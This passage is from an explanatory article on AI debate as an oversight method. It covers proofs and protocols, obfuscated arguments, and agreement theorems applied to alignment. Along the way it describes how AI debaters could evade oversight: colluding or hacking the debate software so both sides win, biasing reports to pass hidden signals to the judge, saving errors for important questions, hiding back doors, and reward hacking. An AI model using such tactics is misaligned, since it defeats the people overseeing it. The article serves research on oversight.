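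To test this by reversing the default, it is fairer to swap the debaters' roles than to make unchallenged claims fail, which would let Bob win every debate by saying nothing. After the swap, Bob writes out the case for "no" and Alice may object. If both are able and motivated, the verdict will usually be the same, and repeating the debate makes exceptions rare.

The default decides more verdicts when Bob is weak. In the earlier example of 100 claims, 30 true and 70 false, suppose Alice defends every claim, Bob never objects to a true one, and the judge makes no mistakes.

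| Share of false claims that Bob catches | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 7 | 19% |
| 50% | 35 | 54% |
| 0% | 70 | 70% |

Bob may also make the same mistakes as Alice, especially if the two are copies of the same model. Suppose both predict that 75% of people would call a study flawed, when only 40% would. Bob then doesn't object, so the judge never asks anyone, even though a single objection would have exposed the error. The proof rules this out by assuming that honest debaters can predict human judgments accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

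A colluding Bob stays silent on purpose. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, but Irving and colleagues warn that a capable system might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win. They also reject rewarding both debaters for honesty, because nobody has an independent measure of honesty and the debaters could agree on lies that sound consistent.

During training, Bob can also lose the ability to object. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a version that starts lying again. Training against a collection of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. A long run of debates without objections looks the same whether Alice is honest or Bob has forgotten how to catch her lying.

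Even a proof that honest play wins doesn't mean that training will find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that don't know the judge's standards and must learn them from verdicts. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, but cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes. Errors by the judge can also multiply. In some cases where the best learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of *d* × *k*. (This *d* has nothing to do with the one in the sampling formula.)

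It would be safer if the judge could check Alice's work without relying on Bob. But if only one step in 10,000 is wrong, a single random check finds it in about one debate in 10,000. Random checks work much better when a few wrong steps can't change the final answer. If Alice must misreport at least 5% of the human judgments to make the answer wrong, 90 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one misreport. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with no opponent for tasks whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. It argues that this requirement is natural, since people make errors and a result that a few errors could overturn means little. For tasks like the contract with 100 clauses, where every answer matters, the judge still needs someone to point to the faulty step.

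### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the work of oversight by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

Their main protocol treats the task as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or names a faulty gate. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge needs log₂ *s* bits to read which gate Bob named, and three more to read that gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

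log₂ *s* + 3.

That makes about 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. Alice's answer stands if Bob finds no fault, so this protocol has the same default as doubly-efficient debate.

The judge can't do much better. A judge that reads *m* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2*ᵐ* different bits it could possibly read. If the answer may depend on any of a million bits in the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes about 20 readings. Letting the judge choose bits at random and err up to a third of the time saves at most about three readings.

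Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly when the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the question's length. In their proof, Alice also writes out the judge's reasoning about the debate, and Bob looks for a mistake in it. So if debate can decide a problem with a polynomial-time judge, it can also do so with a judge who reads very little.

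The 23 bits and the 19.9 million human judgments measure different things. The judge of a circuit can easily settle a dispute about one gate, because the correct output is a fixed fact. Whether 75% of people would call a study flawed has to be estimated, and a precise estimate needs a large sample. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that finding the crucial step can take little work, but settling it may take a lot. They list human value judgments and debaters with limited computing power among the problems they leave open.

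### What else the judge learns

Bob's objections can test whether Alice's reports are accurate, but not why she chose them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose what else the judge learns. Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause. Bob has nothing to gain by objecting, because the evidence is accurate and the bridge is unsafe. But the judge may later have to decide who should pay for repairs, and Alice's evidence could influence that decision.

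Alice doesn't need to say anything false. Holland and colleagues describe a program that searches a list for any one marked entry. If three quarters of the marked entries are in the first half, a random search returns one from that half 75% of the time. Each answer is correct but is also evidence about where the other marked entries are. A debater who can choose where to search can strengthen or weaken that evidence.

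In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can send such a signal through the probabilities she reports. Holland and colleagues have her raise every probability by a small amount Δ if the hidden claim is true, and lower it by Δ if it is false. Against an honest Bob, a bias below 1/(16*d*) changes her chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. For *K* = 1 this limit is 1/2400, well below the difference of 1/300 at which Bob objects. But the recorded answers gradually reveal the direction of the bias, just as many tosses can reveal a slightly weighted coin. The information in the answers grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. With a bias near 1/2400 and steps close to even odds, the judge needs millions of steps to learn much.

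To fix this, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a persistent drift over the last *W* steps, even if no single report is wrong enough to justify an objection. The judge then samples human judgments for all *W* steps and adds up how far they differ from Alice's reports, with positive and negative differences offsetting each other. Random errors therefore largely cancel out, while a constant bias accumulates. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, but an Alice who biases her reports by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most once in 150 debates.

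Bob needs a window of at least 256 steps to catch a bias of 1/2400 when *d* is 150. By the formula that Holland and colleagues use, one such objection takes about 11 billion samples, more than 500 times as many as an ordinary objection. To catch a bias half as large, Bob needs a window four times as long.

The remedy also targets only a bias that always points the same way. If Alice raised her reports on odd steps and lowered them on even ones, the differences would cancel, but a judge who knew the pattern could still read the signal. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep the hidden information confidential. There may be no general way to keep it confidential. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result to debate. The original result concerns hiding the evidence behind a claim from those who check it, and the extension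 applies when the honest opponent has limited computing power, as any real one would.

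## What happens to true claims whose support is hard to check?

In most of these protocols, the judge relies on Bob to point out where Alice went wrong. But Bob can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

### An error that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gives an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor from 2 to some number *X*, and none between *X* and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these claims must be false. A debater who could always tell which one could find a factor by halving the range about 1,024 times, but no known method finds a factor quickly. An honest debater with ordinary computing power therefore has to guess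 which claim is false.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know it contains an error but neither can feasibly locate it. The debaters in the proof by Irving and colleagues have unlimited computing power, so they would find the error. When two equally matched debaters have limited computing power, the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. The judge can't easily tell the two cases apart, because random checks will usually miss a single error in a long argument.

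This example probably wouldn't fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the fast test. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, in which they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. To construct one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer being defended is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

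Honest arguments on the same questions were also long. Two of them each contained about 30 claims when debaters had expanded less than half of the argument. If the conclusion requires all 30 claims to be true and the judge gives each an independent 96% chance, the conclusion has only a 29% chance by the judge's estimates. An expert may know the answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and explaining them can take far more steps than the expert's own reasoning did. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems, whose short computations may become infeasibly long when rewritten for a human judge.

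It isn't clear how often this problem would arise in practice. Barnes has since suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving considers most later experiments too weak to detect the problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that theory predicts debate will not converge even to approximate honesty unless someone solves the problem.

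A default decides whether arguments that are hard to check win. The 2019 rules of Barnes and her colleagues let unrefuted arguments stand, so obfuscated arguments win. Reversing the rule would defeat them, along with many long arguments that are correct. Complexity theorists call a protocol sound if it rejects false claims and complete if true claims can win. Barnes points out that a judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is doing so without rejecting too many true claims.

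### Estimating instead of objecting

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. They then repeat the following steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
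2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities imply that his old one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

Suppose Bob gave a claim 90%, Alice called this too high, and his new probabilities for the subclaims imply only 50%. Alice then gains 0.4 times the stake for that round, and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

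Obfuscation now gains Alice very little. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say so and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average gain of zero. Bob doesn't need to find the false subclaim as long as Alice can't improve on his probabilities.

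If Alice is honest and knows the answer to every subclaim, she can follow Bob's largest error from round to round. Either he moves towards the truth at some point and contradicts his earlier estimate, or the human judge contradicts him at the end. The stakes rise each round so that what Alice gains from the contradiction outweighs her earlier losses.

But Bob can avoid being caught if small errors about the subclaims add up to a large error about the claim. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 true subclaims. Bob can give the claim 0% and each subclaim 99% by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice will never find him off by more than one percentage point on a subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong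 with probability at most ε, the resulting answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For the claim that needs all 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

With the corrected definition, an honest Alice who has a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1),

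where *d* is the depth of the debate. Against any given Alice, some Bob can hold her average payoff to roughly this amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Lying therefore lowers her average reward, which is what training needs. Bob's work is only moderately greater than Alice's if she uses few subclaims, but the bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. That is about a billion for 10 subclaims and a billion billion for 20. UK AISI lists reducing Bob's cost as an open problem.

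The guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge will reach the right verdict on any particular one. UK AISI warns that this matters more for capable systems, because an advanced AI might be able to choose where its errors occur, while standard learning theory treats them as random. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 answers would be much more dangerous if it could save its errors for the most important questions.

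The guarantee also requires Bob to adapt to Alice. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. Bob has to be the follower because the proof builds his probabilities around a particular Alice, whereas an honest Alice has a strategy that works against every Bob. Bob's probabilities start at even odds and are adjusted until that Alice can no longer tell them from the truth. If Alice then changes her strategy, she may be able to exploit the old probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

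The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it can't be used to build one, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It also assumes that Bob has the same abilities as Alice. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving concedes that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. *How to Avoid Debate* lists equal ability as one of debate's assumptions that may be unrealistic.

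### Letting chance choose what to check

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the corrected prover-estimator protocol, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses immediately, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A human judges the last subclaim.

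Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it. If she counts 66 such papers and the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 are sound and support it, so she must have lied about at least 17. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and find a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. If she counts only 50, she may have lied about just one, and Bob must check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

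| Papers that Alice says support the claim (of 99) | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column generalises this to any rule for combining subclaims. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in it would reverse the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity measures how thinly errors that change the conclusion can be spread over the subclaims. To calculate it, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of at least 0, and

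maximise the sum of all *w*(*B*), subject to: for every subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and like every linear program it has a mirror image, called its dual. Here the weights *t*(*i*) belong to the subclaims, each is at least 0, and the task is to

minimise the sum of all *t*(*i*), subject to: for every sensitive block *B*, the weights of the subclaims in *B* add up to at least 1.

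Both problems have the same optimum, which is also the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. Bob uses the dual solution to choose a subclaim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each of those papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get 0, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

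To catch a false claim in a debate with d rounds, Bob has to pick a false subclaim in every round, which happens with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the complete tree ends in 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, pieces of evidence, but about 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgment, are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. At a minute per judgment, that takes about 79 hours.

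This calculation assumes that the people who judge the last subclaims never make a mistake. If they wrongly rule against an honest Alice in 1 of every 1,000 debates, she has less than a 1% chance of getting through all 4,700 without a loss. The judge could instead compare the number of losses with the number expected from human error, but this would require several times as many debates and an accurate estimate of the error rate.

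If human judgments are reliable, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters: it is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, and an honest Bob defeats a false claim with near certainty if the two repeat the debate often enough. Unlike the prover-estimator guarantee, this holds for each individual question. Bob only has to understand how Alice's subclaims support the conclusion. He doesn't have to know the answers to them or adapt to Alice. This removes much of the worry about Alice being stronger than Bob, although everyone must still agree that correct answers to the subclaims would settle the claim.

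Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better while learning about human judgments only by asking for them. If every split in Alice's argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false must ask at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ*ᵈ*

questions. For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is at least 1,004. The proof finds a set of final answers that would reverse the conclusion but that the checker is unlikely to ask about. Someone could change those answers, and the checker would usually notice nothing. An honest Bob doesn't help here, because the proof counts his questions together with the judge's.

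The bound doesn't cover a Bob who can already predict human judgments, and Li and colleagues leave open whether such knowledge could help. Doubly-efficient debate reduces the human's work to a single disputed step, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument, which here could mean 9.5 billion pieces of evidence. Removing the opposing debater doesn't avoid the problem either. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof that protocols with a single prover can't efficiently check every computation that relies on outside judgments.

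### Losing because the support is fragile

Both new protocols reject a claim if Alice can't support it with a stable argument, so a rejected claim may still be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol "errs on the side of safety" in these cases, and argue that it has to, because it can't distinguish true from false claims when the support is unstable.

In the earlier example of 100 claims, 30 true and 70 false, suppose Alice has a stable argument for 18 of the true ones, and the debates otherwise work perfectly. The procedure accepts those 18 and rejects the other 82, including 12 true claims. Every accepted claim is then true, but so are about 15% of the rejected ones. If fragile arguments won by default instead, the same 18 claims would still win, but Alice could also offer a fragile argument for every false claim. The procedure might then accept all 100 claims, and acceptance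 would not help separate the true ones from the false ones.

Li and colleagues' protocol at least shows whether Alice lost because she made a claim that human judgment contradicted or because Bob showed that her argument was too sensitive. Only the first reason is evidence that her answer is false. Another test is to have Alice defend the opposite answer. If both arguments are rejected as too sensitive, the rejections don't indicate which answer is true.

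Li and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise human judgments all being right. A long proof tests this defence. Suppose the limits are ρ = 4 and five rounds, and Alice has a correct proof with 1,024 necessary steps. She can split it into four parts, then split each part into four, until she reaches single steps. Each split has a sensitivity of exactly 4, so she wins. If the proof needs one more step, it no longer fits within the limits and she loses, even though every step is correct. The same limits allow billions of pieces of evidence if every conclusion rests on a two-thirds majority.

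Barnes, commenting on the first version of prover-estimator debate, thought its definition of stability excluded all arguments of this kind. The corrected definition allows chains, but debate then saves no work because the number of debates needed grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The defence is convincing if people have to judge the steps. If they misjudge one step in 1,000, independently of each other, and check all the steps of a 5,000-step argument, the chance that they judge every one correctly is less than 1%. Even a complete check would then be weak evidence about whether the argument is flawless.

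It is much less convincing for mathematical proofs, whose steps a computer can check exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring mathematical subclaims to be proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and using debate for the rest.

Some claims that matter for safety fall between these cases. A large program has no hidden back door only if every part of it is harmless, and deciding whether a part is harmless may take human judgment. Adding evidence for each part doesn't remove the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and a majority of three tests decides whether each is harmless. Alice can hide one harmful part by lying about two of the 3,000 tests. Checking one test at random finds a lie with probability 1/1,500, which is lower than the 1/1,000 chance of finding the harmful part by checking one part at random.

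Alice needs a different kind of argument, in which a single fault would make many pieces of evidence false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer whose tests cover the code broadly, so that the code is probably correct even if no single test is conclusive. This works for bugs that cause many tests to fail, but code with a back door that opens only for one secret password would pass almost all of the tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many important questions have stable arguments.

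### Can debaters learn to play this way?

Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to learn than Stackelberg equilibria, but they report no training experiments. The reward for honesty can also be very small. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice wins every debate, but a dishonest one may win up to 1,023 out of 1,024.

In the November 2026 work by Lechner and colleagues, the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts. Nobody tells them the true answer, so they can't be sure which of their past answers were wrong. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, which equals the number of mistakes that the best debaters that cooperate and don't randomise make in the worst case. If it is infinite, no such debaters can learn the task with a limited number of mistakes, even if every question has a winning honest strategy.

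For opposed debaters, the result depends on exactly what the opponent tries to minimise. In one example, the same question comes up in every training round, and the debater that proposes the answer can use either of two arguments. With one argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the opponent says, and with the other, the judge follows the opponent. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which, and keeps the same answer and argument until it loses.

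Suppose the opponent only tries to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer always has an unbeatable argument, so all the opponent's strategies look equally good, including always agreeing. The proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the argument that lets the opponent decide. If the opponent agrees, they win the judge's approval for the wrong answer in every round and never learn otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds, this produces at least 250 mistakes on average.

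Lechner and colleagues get a better result by counting only the losses the opponent could have avoided, which they call regret. The opponent's best strategy is then to object every time, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5, however long the training lasts. But minimising regret doesn't help with the cases mentioned earlier, which opposed debaters can never learn.

Li and colleagues' protocol makes Bob's part easier to learn, because he can use the structure of the argument to calculate which subclaims to check. Alice still has to learn how people will judge the subclaims.

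## Do people who keep exchanging opinions have to agree on the truth?

In the debates described so far, the two sides never have to agree, because a judge ends the dispute. Researchers have also studied conversations without a judge, in which two honest people keep telling each other their opinions. Under certain assumptions, the two must end up with the same opinion without needing a default, but that opinion can still be wrong.

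### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with a common prior can't "agree to disagree". Bayesians start with probabilities and update them on new evidence by the rules of probability, and a common prior means that both people start with the same probabilities. Even if they then see different evidence, their current probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson points out that this holds even if neither person has any idea what sort of evidence the other has.

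To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that Alice gives rain a 70% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Alice's probability must then be 70% in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. If we group these situations by what Alice has seen, rain has a 70% chance in each group, so it has a 70% chance overall. If we group them by what Bob has seen, the same reasoning gives rain a 40% chance overall. Under their common prior, the same set of situations can't have two different chances of rain, so the two numbers must be equal.

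### Talking until nobody changes their mind

Hearing each other's opinions once usually isn't enough for people to agree, because each person then has a reason to change their own. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that if two people take turns announcing their current probabilities, and the number of possible situations is finite, they reach common knowledge of the same probability after finitely many messages.

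Suppose one of a machine's nine components is faulty, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and the warranty covers only components 3 and 4. Alice and Bob want to know how likely it is that the warranty covers the fault. Alice's test shows whether the faulty component is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob's test shows whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's test works but not its result. The faulty component is number 1.

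| Speaker | Components the speaker considers possible | Stated probability | What the statement rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9 (Alice would have said 0) |
| Bob | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5 and 6 (Bob would have said 0) |
| Alice | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4 (Alice would now have said 1) |
| Bob | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing |

Alice says 1/3 twice, and Bob learns something new each time. They agree on the same probability they would have calculated by comparing their test results. The warranty doesn't cover component 1, so the right answer is no, but their evidence isn't good enough to show it.

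Such a conversation can take very long if each message contains little information. Crescenzi (2022), in *Learning to agree over large state spaces*, gives an example in which three people have different clues about a whole number, which is 4. They could find it immediately by sharing their clues, but they may only name the number or say that they don't know it. They all have to say "I don't know" infinitely many times before one of them can work it out. Until then they all give the same answer, although they would have disagreed at the start if the number had been 5. Aaronson mentions cases in which two people nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply after one more message. A rule that stops a discussion as soon as everyone gives the same answer can therefore stop it too early.

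If approximate agreement is enough, Aaronson shows that the conversation can be fairly short. Alice's and Bob's estimates will be within *ε* of each other, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, after at most

1/(*δε*²)

messages. To come within 25 percentage points of each other with 75% probability, they need at most 64 messages. For 10 points and 90%, the limit is 1,000. It doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

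The proof uses the average of the squared estimates over all situations, weighted by the common prior. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob combines it with his own evidence. The average square of his new estimate then exceeds the average square of hers by the average squared difference between the two. As long as the two estimates differ by more than *ε* with probability at least *δ*, each message raises the average square by more than *δε*². Estimates between 0 and 1 can't have an average square above 1, so there can be at most 1/(*δε*²) such messages.

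The messages don't have to be precise either. Each person can just say whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an observer who has heard only the conversation. Aaronson's proof then allows for up to 3,072 times as many messages, though he didn't try to reduce that constant.

The probabilities in this result come from the common prior, so the result guarantees only that both people expect to agree. If their prior is badly wrong, the real situation may be one they considered very unlikely, and Aaronson thinks it would be difficult to prove anything about that case.

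### Agreeing without using the evidence

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner describe a simple case in which two people agree but get no closer to the truth. In terms of coins, Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins and estimate the probability that the coins match. Alice sees heads, but Bob's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she says 1/2. She would have said the same if she had seen tails, so Bob learns nothing from her and also says 1/2. Their agreement is common knowledge, and repeating their estimates won't change it, even though together they have enough evidence to be certain. If someone has to turn their 1/2 into a yes or a no, the answer will be the default whether or not the coins match.

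People can also agree confidently on a wrong answer. Suppose a program accepts one of ten possible keys and a configuration file contains one of the same ten, each chosen at random. An attacker can get in only if the two match. One reviewer reads the program and another reads the file. Whichever key they see, each reports a 90% chance that the system is safe. A judge who accepts any claim with a probability above 50% will call every system safe, including the one in ten that isn't. Reversing the default wouldn't change these verdicts, because the reviewers appear to have settled the question.

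In both examples, each piece of evidence doesn't help on its own, but together they settle the question. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy if the two people's evidence consists of "substitutes", meaning that Alice's evidence improves an estimate no more for someone who already has Bob's evidence than for someone who doesn't. They measure improvement by how much the average squared error falls. With the coins, learning what Alice saw reduces this error by 1/4 for someone who knows Bob's coin and not at all for someone who doesn't, so the condition fails.

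The condition holds trivially if Alice and Bob have seen the same evidence. It also holds if they are estimating a total, such as a repair bill, and each knows one of its two independent parts. Alice's part is worth just as much to someone who knows Bob's as to someone who doesn't. The inequality must hold however a conversation might narrow down what each of them has seen, and Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong requirement. Small violations weaken the result only slightly.

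Let *a* and *b* be Alice's and Bob's estimates, *μ* the estimate they would make with all their evidence combined, and E the average over all situations. The theorem says that

if ¼ E[(*a* − *b*)²] ≤ *ε*, then E[(*a* − *μ*)²] ≤ 10*ε*^(1/3),

and the same for Bob. This requires very close agreement. To guarantee that Alice is typically within 0.1 of the combined estimate, *ε* has to be one in a billion, which means that Alice and Bob typically differ by only about 0.00006. If they typically differ by more than about 0.06, the theorem guarantees nothing, because a squared error on this scale can't exceed 1 anyway.

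"Accurate" here means close to the estimate that the combined evidence supports. Two people can be accurate in this sense and still believe something false if the evidence is misleading or the prior is wrong. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) accordingly states Aumann's theorem for a prior that is "common and correct".

Larger groups can do better if each member has independent evidence. *Making Consensus Tractable* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2018) studies a committee that votes repeatedly on whether to hire a candidate, with each member seeing all earlier votes. If the members are honest Bayesians who start at even odds, they always become unanimous, and the probability that they are all correct by the second round approaches 1 as the committee grows.

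The second round of voting can correct a wrong decision in the first. Suppose a good candidate impresses 90% of interviewers and a bad one impresses 60%. If each member first votes by their own impression, a large committee will give even a bad candidate a majority. But the members can then see that 60% is too few for a good candidate, and they correct the decision in the next vote. Mossel and Tamuz note, however, that the combined evidence doesn't always support the final vote.

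A strong shared starting belief can prevent a group from learning anything. In another of their examples, everyone starts out 90% sure that the answer is yes, and each member's private evidence is right only 51% of the time. Such weak evidence can't change anyone's vote, so they all vote yes immediately and nobody learns anything from the votes. The starting belief has acted as a default. In a group of 10,000, if the true answer is no, about 5,100 members will typically have evidence for no, and combining everyone's evidence would reduce the probability of yes from 90% to about 0.3%.

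### Alignment as agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this theory to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) develops it further. In Nayebi's framework, *N* parties, some human and some AI, have to agree on *M* objectives, such as honesty, privacy and harmlessness. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of the *D* possible states of the world relevant to it. The parties exchange messages until, for each objective, any two of them have estimates within *ε* of each other with probability above 1 − *δ*. They don't need a common prior. The distance *ν* measures how far apart their priors are, and for two single priors it is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If one party gives two states 60% and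 40% and another gives them 50% each, *ν* is 0.2.

Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, the number of bits the parties must exchange grows at least in proportion to

*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*).

No amount of intelligence or computing power avoids this. A larger bound,

*M* × *N*² × (*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)),

applies to a narrower class of protocols, in which the parties first construct a common prior by a particular method and no single bit changes their beliefs by more than a fixed factor. The table gives a sense of scale for one person and one AI system that have to come within 0.01 of each other. It uses logarithms to base 2 and leaves out constant factors.

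| What they have to agree on | Bound used | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One objective | First | 27 |
| Five objectives | First | 133 |
| A separate objective for each state of a world with 50 yes-or-no features | First | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| One objective in that world, with priors 0.2 apart | Second | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable, and that people should choose a small set of objectives instead. Agreement is still possible under his bounds, and he gives a procedure that always reaches it, but the number of messages grows in proportion to *D*.

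A reader commenting on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's plain-language summary, suggests that an AI system could learn most human values from its training text, so that people would only have to point it to the right ones. Nayebi replies that the system would still have to resolve the same ambiguity during training, and that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader accepts this but notes that 30 trillion tokens of text already contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. The reader's point seems right, since the theorem bounds the total number of bits and people may have to supply very few of them.

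Limited computing power makes agreement much harder still. Nayebi considers two parties with a common prior who only have to come within 0.5 of each other half the time, but whose conversation must be hard to tell from one between perfect Bayesians. He estimates the number of basic operations at a figure with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one particular procedure, so it doesn't exclude faster ones. The difficulty also depends on requiring the parties to imitate Bayesians. Without that requirement, as Aaronson points out, they could agree without exchanging any messages by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/2.

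Nayebi proves that some cases take time exponential in *D* for procedures that learn about the world by sampling it, because rare events hardly ever appear in the samples. He infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people measure its performance, is unavoidable when there are very many possible states. He therefore recommends focusing oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

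Agreement may be the wrong target, since people and AI systems could agree on something false or harmful. Nayebi's definition requires only that the parties' estimates be close to each other, not to the truth. Nayebi defends the idealised setting as a benchmark, arguing that if alignment is hard even for perfectly rational parties with perfect communication, it can only be harder in practice.

This is a good defence of the lower bounds. If everyone's estimates are close to the truth, they are also close to each other, so getting everyone to be right is at least as hard as getting them to agree. The defence doesn't cover the procedure that always reaches agreement, because the parties may agree on the wrong answer. The bounds are also less of an obstacle to debate than they may appear, because a debate usually concerns a single question, for which the first bound is tiny.

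### Debaters who are paid to win

In a June 2026 talk on the same work, Nayebi describes the ideal parties as "Bayes-rational cooperative agents". Debaters in a zero-sum game are not cooperative, and they only partly meet the other assumptions.

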